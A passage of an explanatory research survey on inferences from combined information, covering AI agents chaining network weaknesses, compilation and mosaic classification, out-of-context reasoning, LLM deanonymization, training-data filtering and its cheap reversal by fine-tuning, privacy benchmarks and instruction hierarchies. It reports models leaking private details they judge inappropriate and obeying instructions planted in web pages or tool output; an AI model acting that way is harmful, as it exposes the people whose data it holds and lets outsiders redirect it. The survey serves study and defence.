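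If an agent does have a map, it can keep it outside the neural network by saving notes in files and writing programs to search them. Long attacks produce more text than a model can read at once. In McFadyen and colleagues' main experiments, the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier text whenever the total passed 130,000 tokens, and AISI used a nearly identical method for The Last Ones. An agent that learns early on that Bill's account opens the file server may therefore lose this fact unless it includes it in the summary or saves it elsewhere.

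Zero Energy therefore tested the whole system, including the model's written reasoning, notes and tools. When it answers questions about chemical elements, GPT-6 Astra can follow several links without writing them down, but AISI's results do not show whether it did so during the attacks.

A more direct test would use pairs of networks with the same machines and weaknesses but different permissions, so that only one network in each pair has a path to the target. A system that models the links should identify the network with the path and explain why the target can't be reached in the other. It should also revise its plan correctly if someone removes a permission halfway through the attack.

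### Finding the path before an attacker does

The same ability can help defenders, who can often break a path by removing one link. In the four-machine example, Bill could use a separate account for the reception PC, one with no rights on the file server. That would stop an intruder at reception from getting any further, even though none of the machines had a fault to repair.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes this kind of search on a test copy of AISI's own research platform. AISI gave models an ordinary researcher's access and asked them to reach data that such a researcher should not be able to read. One model found a chain of five independent steps that led to other users' data, for less than £150. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. AISI has since closed the path.

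How AISI used the models affected what they found. Models that only read the platform's source code produced the longest list of apparently serious faults. Experienced engineers had to spend a lot of time sorting through it, and many of the faults turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit. In some cases, the model had not checked whether another part of the code already prevented the problem. Models found the five-step chain only when they could act in the running system, either alone or with a person approving each action.

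Models can also find connections between weaknesses by reading code, if someone organises the work around those connections. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month-long trial in which teams from nine British government organisations used models to search their public code. They found 407 weaknesses for £13,000. One team used ordinary scanning programs to list possible faults, then had models look for ways to combine them into an attack. The models could also trace a weakness from one service into another, which the Centre says traditional scanners cannot do. People still had to check the findings, and the models produced them much faster than the security teams could confirm and fix them.

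## Secrets revealed by combination: the US rule on compilations

A set of documents can reveal a secret that no single document contains. Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets US officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship". No later order appears to have replaced this one. A NASA regulation that restates the rule, *Compilation* (2013), was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in May 2025.

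### The two conditions

Suppose that a government laboratory has two unclassified documents:

| Document | Entry |
|---|---|
| Staff directory | Ann, specialist in submarine batteries, Building 7 |
| Budget | Project Heron, Building 7 |

A reader who has both documents can guess that Project Heron concerns submarine batteries, although this appears in neither document. The new information is a relation between the project and the batteries, which the reader finds in two hops, with Building 7 as the bridge entity.

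The first condition is that the relationship itself meets the standards for classification. Section 1.4 of the order, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*, limits classification to listed subjects, such as weapons systems and intelligence sources. Officials must also reasonably expect disclosure to cause "identifiable or describable damage to the national security". If Ann specialized in canteen furniture, officials could not classify the pair.

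The second condition is that no single item already reveals the relationship. If the budget read "Project Heron (submarine batteries)", the directory would add nothing, and officials would have to classify the budget.

Some classification specialists think officials should rarely need the rule. They argue that if two items together reveal a secret, at least one was sensitive and should have been classified from the start. In this example, the laboratory could keep the building numbers secret and release everything else.

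The best-known case predates this order and arose under a different law, the Atomic Energy Act. In 1979, the US government sued to stop The Progressive magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, said he had used only unclassified sources. The government argued, among other things, that it could censor public information if combining it would cause grave harm. A judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. Classifying a compilation does little to protect it if other people can assemble it from the same public sources.

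The rule later became part of routine work. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the head of the US Navy had told the people who classify its information to pay more attention to compilations. An earlier order with the same wording was in force at the time.

### The mosaic argument

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a US agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Agencies sometimes withhold an item that looks harmless on the grounds that an adversary could combine it with others, like tiles in a mosaic.

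CIA v. Sims (1985) concerned records of MKULTRA, the CIA's research on controlling human behaviour. The Supreme Court let the agency withhold the names of institutions as well as researchers, because someone who knew the field could often work out the researcher from the institution. In 2003, a federal appeals court accepted a broader version of the argument. It let the government withhold the names of hundreds of people detained after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because a full list might show terrorist groups how the investigation was going.

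Critics object that this reasoning can justify withholding almost anything, because any fact could reveal a secret when combined with others, and a judge who sees only that fact can't tell what an adversary already has. According to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1*, courts also generally accept an agency's explanation for withholding classified records if it is plausible and reasonably specific, unless other evidence contradicts it or suggests bad faith. But judges can inspect the records in private, and one who did found that the FBI had wrongly blacked out unclassified parts of a document about a public seminar.

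The objection has less force against the compilation rule, because the agency holds all the items and can state the relationship they reveal. A judge in a mosaic case could likewise ask the agency which relationship the item would complete and what else an adversary would have to know.

### A model that worked out an unnamed city

Both arguments assume that someone will combine the documents. This is a lot of work for a person, since even 1,000 documents contain more than 166 million groups of three. A language model trains on far more than 1,000 documents, so it might combine them without being asked.

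Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran the first clear experiment on this. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 short questions and answers about five places with names such as "City 50337". Each answer gave a distance or a compass direction, nearly always between one of these places and a known city at least 2,000 km away. City 50337, for example, was about 16,900 km from Sydney and 11,800 km from Santiago. These distances place it on a circle around Sydney and another around Santiago. The circles cross at two points, and a third distance shows which one is right. No single training example reveals that City 50337 is Paris.

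The researchers then asked the models about the cities directly, without any distances in the prompt and without a chain of thought. Ten fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time on average. When they had to pick a common local food from five options, with the wrong ones from nearby countries, they gave the right food a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. The models had probably identified the cities during training. They are unlikely to have recalled the distances and solved the problem when asked, because GPT-3.5 failed when the prompt contained up to 200 of the training examples.

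There were four other tasks:

| Task | What each training example showed | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | One flip of a named coin | How biased the coin was | Low accuracy, but some information about the bias |
| Functions | One input and output of a named function, such as 19 and 6 | The rule, such as "divide by 3 and round down" | Stated most of the simple rules |
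| Parity | Whether several hidden values, each 0 or 1, had an odd or even sum | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the right value |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Both rules | Poor, but better than chance |

The coin experiment shows how much evidence a model can gather across training examples. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% reliability, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, and each training example contained only one flip. The researchers could tell from the probabilities the models gave which of the two coins a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all 8 for GPT-4.

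These successes can be reconciled with Balesni and colleagues' finding that models could not combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, because every example about City 50337 contains the same name. Training can adjust the model's representation of that name until it fits all the distances, and a representation close to that of Paris fits them well. Treutlein and colleagues also suggest that names help, and the poor results for the mixture of functions, which had no names, are consistent with this.

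The experiment was easier than inferring a dangerous fact from ordinary training data. Almost every example was relevant, whereas real clues are scattered among billions of unrelated documents. The researchers also chose famous cities because GPT-3.5 tends strongly to answer with them, and it answered Istanbul when the distances pointed to Ankara. They concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences where it mattered for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave it, and both models are now old. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) notes a related ability found since then: models can describe behaviour they were trained to show.

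### Identifying people from ordinary posts

A model combines facts more easily when they are in its context and it can write out its reasoning. Much of the evidence for this concerns privacy. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding, made long before language models, that postcode, birth date and sex together identify 87% of people in the United States. Roughly 30,000 postcodes, 30,000 possible birth dates and two sexes make about 1.8 billion combinations for fewer than 350 million people, so most combinations fit one person or nobody.

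Ordinary posts contain the same kind of clues, but older software could not use them in that form. Someone might mention a tram ride to work in one post, a hot Christmas in another and a public holiday in late January in a third. Each detail fits millions of people, but together they suggest Melbourne. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues tested whether models could infer attributes such as place, income and sex from real Reddit profiles. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of having people do the work. Lermen and colleagues point out that the threat to privacy comes from this lower cost, so models do not need to notice more than a skilled investigator would.

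Lermen and colleagues went beyond describing people to identifying them. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person for 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. The researchers estimate that a human investigator could need hours to do what the agent did in minutes, but they did not test human investigators on the same profiles.

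In a larger test, the system had to find the Hacker News accounts of 987 LinkedIn users among about 89,000 candidates. It could decline to answer when unsure. Precision is the share of its answers that were right, and recall is the share of all the users whose accounts it found:

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Matching lists of attributes, as in older attacks | 0.1% | 0.1% |
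| Finding the most similar profile | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Having a reasoning model compare the most similar profiles | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Overall similarity works well for narrowing the list of candidates, but many programmers in the same city have similar profiles. The reasoning model can check whether several specific details all fit one person.

Another test, on film discussions, shows the effect of combination most directly. The researchers split each Reddit user's posts into two profiles by forum and had the system match the profiles using only opinions about films. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of users who had discussed one film in both profiles and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more.

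These figures probably overstate the danger to a careful person. People who link their accounts publicly may also reveal more in their posts, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than two separate accounts would. In these tests, everyone also had a match to find. Let π be the share of people who do have one. Then

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

where T is the share of matchable people whom the system identifies correctly, M the share for whom it names the wrong person, and F the share of people without a match for whom it names somebody anyway. Suppose that T is 50%, M is 2% and F is 1%. If everyone has a match, 96% of the answers are right. If only one person in a hundred has a match, 33% are. An attacker can compensate by answering only when the evidence is very strong. Lermen and colleagues calculate that their system could still find about 9% of matchable people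 at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match.

### What redaction has to remove

Blacking out the sentence that states a secret does not protect it if other sentences imply it. The redactor also has to remove at least one item from every combination that implies the secret. If A and B together imply it, and so do B and C, removing B is enough. If the combinations are A with B and C with D, the redactor has to remove at least one item from each pair. Listing the combinations is the difficult part because some include facts from outside the document, so the redactor faces the same uncertainty as a judge in a mosaic case.

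Anthropic's release of interviews with 125 scientists illustrates the problem. The company had partly redacted the transcripts, but many of the scientists described their research, and those descriptions could lead a reader to published papers with their names on them. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of the transcripts. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged 9 of the names correct, though they could not fully confirm them.

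Redaction sometimes works. Lermen and colleagues cite a study in which the best language models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions, although they did well on Wikipedia text. They suggest having AI agents try to identify people in a dataset before its release, because nobody can undo a release. Such a test can find combinations of details that a human reviewer missed. If the agents identify nobody, that is weaker evidence about the dataset's safety, because a later model may do better.

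### Filtering training data

Developers can try to keep a model from learning something dangerous by removing the documents that teach it from the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such filtering as effective against some unwanted abilities, but difficult because of its cost, its errors and the harm it can do to the rest of the data. Filtering may also fail, as redaction does, when the remaining documents imply what was removed.

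This has not been a large problem for specialised facts so far. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on general text after removing documents about potential biological threats. Their stricter filter removed 8 to 9% of all documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about these subjects when the prompt did not include answer options, and their general abilities did not suffer. Models of this size evidently could not reconstruct the missing facts from the remaining text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge because such knowledge comes from a small share of documents. They do not expect it to work for general tendencies, such as rudeness.

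Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical words and phrases from training data rather than whole documents, so an article on farming would lose a medical remark but keep the rest. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. The filter detects text that contains medical knowledge, but they acknowledge that other text can build the same ability without stating any of that knowledge.

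*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026), a study of chess, shows most clearly how much models can learn from other text. When a king is in check, the player has to deal with the threat at once. Marosi and Antal trained models only on games in which no check occurred, then showed them the first check in new games. Among the legal replies, these models ranked the player's actual move first in 65 to 68% of games, compared with 68 to 71% for models trained on all games. They had learned almost everything about which reply is best from ordinary play, but much less about the rule itself. Another model, which could read replies to check but was never trained to predict them, gave 48% of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model.

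Marosi and Antal also worked out what happens when a filter misses some examples. Let f be the share of a skill's examples that remain in training. For models that have made equal progress on everything else, the odds of a legal reply to check are

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

where odds(0) reflects what the rest of the data teaches. Suppose that the odds are 20 to 1 with all the examples and 1 to 1 with none, which correspond to 95% and 50%. If the filter misses a tenth of the examples, the odds are 2.9 to 1, or 74%, so the model keeps more than half of the gain. The formula predicted results well for replies to check and for the capitals of countries, but less well for other skills.

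Protein models can similarly learn something about viral proteins from other proteins, but far from everything. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) filtered the training data of models that predict protein sequences. When they removed only viral proteins, larger models still got better at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses, but the improvement from the smallest model to the largest was 36% of what it was without the filter.

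A filtered model also needs less training than a new model to learn the missing material. Marosi and Antal's chess models learned to answer check with less than 1% of the training a new model would need, not counting a short warm-up. They needed 2.4 to 16 times as much training to learn an arbitrary rule of equal difficulty as to learn the true one, so they had already learned much of what answering check requires. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest model's performance on viral proteins for $47 to $79 of computing. *DETER* (2026) reports that a filtered model with about 1 billion weights caught up on medical text after 100,000 tokens. When the researchers had also trained the model against medical text from the start, it needed 2.09 million tokens, which is still very little.

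O'Brien and colleagues' models were more resistant, withstanding training on up to 305 million tokens about biological threats, though these studies used different tests. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that even this much training costs less than $100, so getting the material may be the larger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the documents and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a truly dangerous collection would probably be harder to assemble.

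Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using facts that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The researchers therefore recommend combining filtering with other safeguards. However, safeguards that check each request separately can miss a purpose that is visible only across several requests.

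## Who may know what, and whose instructions count

A fact may be fine to tell one person but a breach of privacy to tell another. An assistant that writes Ann's emails therefore has to represent who is sharing the fact, who is receiving it, and whom it is about, which a list of sensitive topics can't capture.

### The five parts of a flow of information

In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information rather than secrecy. Under her theory, contextual integrity, a flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of its area of life, such as health care or work. These norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the terms of transmission, such as "in confidence" or "for money".

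Suppose that Ann has epilepsy and her doctor passes on the diagnosis:

| Recipient | Terms | Appropriate? |
|---|---|---|
| A specialist | In confidence, for Ann's treatment | Yes |
| Ann's employer | Without Ann's knowledge | No |
| Ann's employer | At Ann's request, so that she can stop working nights | Yes |
| A marketing company | For money | No |

The sender, the subject and the diagnosis are the same throughout, so no label on the diagnosis, such as "private", can determine all four answers. A rule about diagnoses and employers is also not enough, because the doctor may tell the employer if Ann asks. The subject matters too, since the doctor may discuss Ann's diagnosis with Ann but not with Bob. "Appropriate" is therefore a relation with five roles, and a system that confuses two of them can reach the opposite of the right answer.

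Nissenbaum argues that one has to specify all five to see what a new technology changes. A street camera, for example, changes the terms on which people are seen, because they can look back at a passer-by but not at whoever is watching through the camera. This is true even if, as the camera's defenders may point out, any passer-by could see the same people.

### ConfAIde

Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, tested language models on such norms with a benchmark called ConfAIde. It has four tiers, which add more of the context step by step. The last column gives the correlation between GPT-4's judgements and people's, where 1 is perfect agreement:

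| Tier | Material | Task | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ten types of information, such as health | Rate how sensitive people find each one | 0.86 |
| 2 | 98 combinations of a type, a recipient and a use | Rate whether the flow meets people's expectations | 0.47 |
| 3 | 270 stories about a secret that one person confided to another | Write what the confidant should say to a third person | 0.10 |
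| 4 | 20 meetings that discuss a secret about someone who joins later | Write a summary or a list of tasks | Not measured |

In one Tier 3 story, Emma gave blood to Oliver, who had a rare disease, and they kept this secret. Jack then tells Emma he has the same disease, and she could comfort him by mentioning Oliver. When people chose between a reply that revealed the secret and one that did not, a majority preferred to reveal it in only 9 of the 270 stories. GPT-4 revealed the secret in 22% of the 270 and ChatGPT in 93%, although the prompt told both to consider privacy norms. A story counted as a failure if any of ten attempts revealed the secret, so ChatGPT could have revealed it in as few as 9.3% of attempts.

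In Tier 4, 39% of GPT-4's summaries and 57% of ChatGPT's contained the secret. The older InstructGPT leaked it in only 9% of its summaries, but 64% of them left out a public announcement that everyone needed, so a low leak rate can mean that a model passes on very little information.

Chain-of-thought reasoning did not help. Mireshghallah and colleagues read ChatGPT's reasoning in Tier 3 failures and found that in 51% of cases it stated the need for privacy, but ChatGPT then revealed the secret anyway. In another 38%, the reasoning treated the third person as already knowing the secret. The second error is a failure of binding, because the model did not correctly track who knew what.

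### Assistants with memory, mail and files

Current assistants remember details from past conversations, which gives them much more to keep apart. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, invented ten users with about 147 personal details each. The models received all of a user's details and wrote messages for about 46 purposes, such as applying for a loan. On average, a message needed about 7 of the details, and about 84 clearly did not belong in it. The results for four of the eight models were:

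| Model | Details revealed at least once where they did not belong | Necessary details included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The models usually picked the right subject but not the right details within it. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82% of the financial facts it needed, but also 14% of the financial facts it should not have received. Some errors were worse, such as giving a divorce case number to an employer's benefits office.

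Small risks also build up over many messages. If a detail has an independent 1% chance of appearing in each message where it does not belong, it has a 33% chance of appearing at least once in 40 messages. GPT-5 revealed 0.1% of the details after one task and 9.6% after 40, and the share reached 25.1% when the researchers ran every task five times. GPT-5 had also labelled which details were inappropriate, by answering as people with three different attitudes to privacy. The researchers kept only the cases on which all three sets of answers agreed, but this method may still have favoured GPT-5.

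Agents that search mail and calendars face the same problem in messier material. In one task from *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a data scientist asks an agent to email her department head about a bigger computing budget. The agent finds the usage figures it needs, but also a remark that the team plays video games when the machines are down. Across 125 such tasks, nine models disclosed something sensitive in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. GPT-5 did so in 27.8%, and the rate nearly doubled when the user listed places to look without checking them for sensitive material. DeepSeek-R1, which had the lowest disclosure rate, conveyed only 53% of the necessary information, compared with 93% for GPT-5.

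The newest models still make many such errors. Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026), in *PiSAs*, tested agents that serve a whole team, with 265 decisions such as scheduling a meeting or discharging a patient. When a single agent had access to everything, it passed on these shares of inappropriate and necessary details:

| Model | Inappropriate details | Necessary details |
|---|---|---|
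| GPT-6 Astra | 19.3% | 90.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8% | 97.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.5% | 97.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.3% | 98.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 0.2% of personal details that had nothing to do with the task, 36% of private details attached to something necessary, such as the medical appointment that makes a colleague unavailable at ten, and 43% of facts that only looked relevant to the decision. Whether models share a fact therefore seems to depend more on whether it relates to the task than on whether the recipient should have it.

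These figures probably overstate the harm. Gupta and colleagues counted a detail if it appeared in any of three attempts, and they examined the notes an agent gathered before deciding, not a message to an outsider. Some of the facts that only looked relevant were also not very private.

### Not knowing a norm and not acting on it

A model may reveal Ann's diagnosis because it can't tell that her employer shouldn't have it, or because it can tell but fails to apply this while writing. ConfAIde seems to show the second failure. ChatGPT was wrong on only 4% of direct questions about whether sharing the secret was acceptable, which is lower than the lowest average leak rate compatible with ConfAIde's results. *Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in an agent that classified private information as sensitive 98.0% of the time but leaked it in 33.1% of cases.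 Its chain of thought rarely mentioned privacy and dealt mostly with finishing the task. In *MPCI-Bench* (2026), which includes pictures, a Qwen model identified the norms well but still shared images in over 90% of the cases where it should not have.

But direct questions can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. The right answer to ConfAIde's question was always "no", so a model that objects to all sharing would get a perfect score. InstructGPT got all of these questions right but failed most questions about which characters knew the secret. A fairer test would pair each improper flow with a proper one that differs in a single role, such as Ann's employer receiving the diagnosis with and without her request.

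Models' internal vectors provide better evidence. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (Wang, Xiong and Shu, 2026) uses pairs of invented information flows with the same subject and content but different recipients and terms. A simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors for such cases also separated acceptable from unacceptable flows in ConfAIde's second tier, scoring up to 0.84, where guessing scores 0.5. Yet Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 role-played scenes.

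The three researchers then shifted Llama's vectors along separate directions for the type of information, the recipient and the terms. Shifting all three together cut disclosures to 5%, while shifting only one made disclosures more common. This suggests that the model's behaviour depends on the combination, as one would expect from Nissenbaum's theory.

The most successful prompt in *Privacy in Action* makes the model list every information flow the task would involve before acting, with its sender, recipient, subject, type and terms. The model then decides whether each flow is appropriate and writes its message using only the approved ones. This reduced GPT-4o's leak rate from 33.1% to 8.3%, with a small loss of helpfulness. When the researchers supplied the correct flows themselves, the rate fell to 4.3%, so some of the remaining leaks came from the model describing the flows wrongly.

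They also examined the 36 leaks that remained when DeepSeek-R1 used this prompt. In 18, the model had misjudged the norm, and in 11 it had judged correctly but leaked the information anyway. It had overlooked the flow in 3, and the other 4 were mostly grading errors. The first two failures need different remedies, because a simple check that removes whatever the model judged improper could prevent the 11 leaks but not the 18.

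### Training models on the norms

Training can address misjudgements. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a method that rewards models for reasoning about what is appropriate to share. With only about 700 invented examples, it substantially reduced inappropriate disclosures in models of several sizes without hurting task performance. The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, an established test with human annotations. Prompting a model to reason this way achieves less. In Fu and colleagues' test, such a prompt lowered GPT-5's violation rate from 27.8% to 22.1%, but also lowered the share of necessary information it conveyed from 93% to 85%.

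Other training can undo these gains. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned to be helpful may start volunteering remembered details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. *Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that agents also become more likely to disclose private information when they see other agents do so.

It is also unclear whose norms a model should learn. *PrivacyLens* (2024) covers only general norms in the United States, and a salary that is public in one country may be private in another. A model trained on such examples could score well and still offend people in other countries.

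### The same sentence from two sources

Whether an assistant should follow an instruction similarly depends on who gave it. Suppose Ann asks her assistant to summarise a language school's web page that includes the exercise instruction "Write your answer in French". The assistant would need to write in French if Ann had typed that sentence herself, but here it is part of the material to summarise. The assistant can't tell from the sentence alone whether to obey it.

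Ann's request and the page both reach the model in one sequence of tokens. The model must bind each instruction to its source, as it must bind the tea to Bob, and then determine how much authority that source has. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes this ability, called following an instruction hierarchy, from ordinary instruction following. A model can be very good at carrying out instructions and still often follow the wrong one when two conflict.

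OpenAI trains its models to rank four sources. System messages, from OpenAI itself, come first, followed by those from the developer of an application, then those from the user, and last the output of tools, such as web pages. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the rule for conflicts as

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply satisfies both, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

where Bᵢ₋₁ is the set of replies that the higher sources allow and Cᵢ is the set that satisfies the next source. Suppose that a developer asks for no more than 50 words, Ann asks for a reply entirely in Italian, and the page asks for one entirely in French. The first two are compatible, so the model should write up to 50 words in Italian. No reply can satisfy the page as well, so the model ignores it.

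Taken literally, this rule allows too much. If the page contained "End with a joke", no higher-ranking instruction would forbid it, and the assistant would add a joke that Ann never wanted. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the company's published rules for its models, notes that the rules address this by having models ignore instructions in untrusted material by default. The rules themselves are also ranked. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a user can't override the ban on helping to build a bomb, but can override the default against abuse by asking for a roast.

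### How well models keep to the ranking

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini to apply the ranking and measured how often it followed the higher source when two sources conflicted:

| Conflict between | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| System and user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer and user | 83% | 95% |
| System and developer | 86% | 86% |

The tasks were easy apart from the conflict between instructions, such as including a certain word, so that a failure would reflect how the model ranked the instructions and not the difficulty of the task. A program graded the answers. The model could have learned a shortcut, such as refusing whenever a prompt mentions a password, so some tasks included a statement that the password was not confidential, and a refusal counted as a failure. The model's score on such tasks rose from 79% to 100%.

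The model's scores in science and mathematics hardly changed, but users liked its answers slightly less. It is harder to explain why the model didn't improve at handling conflicts between system and developer instructions. The training may have taught it to give users less weight without teaching it the whole order of priority.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports much less agreement among eight other models. The test gave models system and user messages that conflicted over format, wording or style. Some models tended to follow the system message, some tended to follow the user message, and for others it made no difference which message an instruction came in. This last group may carry out instructions well, but it does not use their source to choose between them. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user, although its internal vectors could be used to predict which message it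 would follow. In an experiment with only four of the conflicts, shifting these vectors raised how often it followed the system message from 13% to 53%.

### Enforcement outside the model

A 95% success rate may be good enough for the language of a summary but not for access to medical records. Developers can also enforce these distinctions with ordinary software, which does not depend on the model's judgement. Because a model can't leak information it hasn't received, *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes checking who the audience is before any memory reaches the model.

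Restricting a model's access to data may also leave it without information it needs. When Gupta and colleagues gave each member of a team a separate agent with only that person's data, the share of inappropriate details that GPT-6 Astra passed on fell from 19.3% to 11.9%. The share of necessary details it gathered also fell, from 90.6% to 69.4%, because the agents had to ask each other for them. Adding a partly shared memory helped GPT-5.6 Sol find more of what it needed, but it also made many more details accessible to the wrong colleagues.

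Another method is to filter the model's output. Filtering GPT-5.6 Sol's output with the *Privacy in Action* procedure reduced the share of inappropriate details it passed on from 24.8% to about 6%, but also reduced the share of necessary details from 97.0% to 77.9%. Such a filter is separate from the model it checks but still relies on a language model's judgement.

Users have their own controls for viewing and deleting memories, but these are less dependable than they look. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. The memories that users could see contained about 20% fewer personal details than the assistants had stored, and all five assistants could still reveal some details after the user had deleted everything.

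To control whose instructions count, a developer can divide the work between two models. One sees only Ann's request and plans the steps. The other reads the web page and returns a summary, but has no access to email or other tools. Software then carries out the plan. A sentence on the page might still affect the language of the summary, but it can't add a step to the plan. The software can also record where each piece of text came from, and ask Ann before it sends a message to an address it found on a web page.

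Such rules have trouble with exceptions that depend on what someone has agreed to. If Ann asks her assistant to do everything on a list Bob emailed her, Bob's instructions count, but only because Ann said to follow them, and only for that list. A program that never follows instructions in an email couldn't do what she asked. Likewise, a rule that always keeps Ann's diagnosis from her employer would block it even when she asks her doctor to send it.
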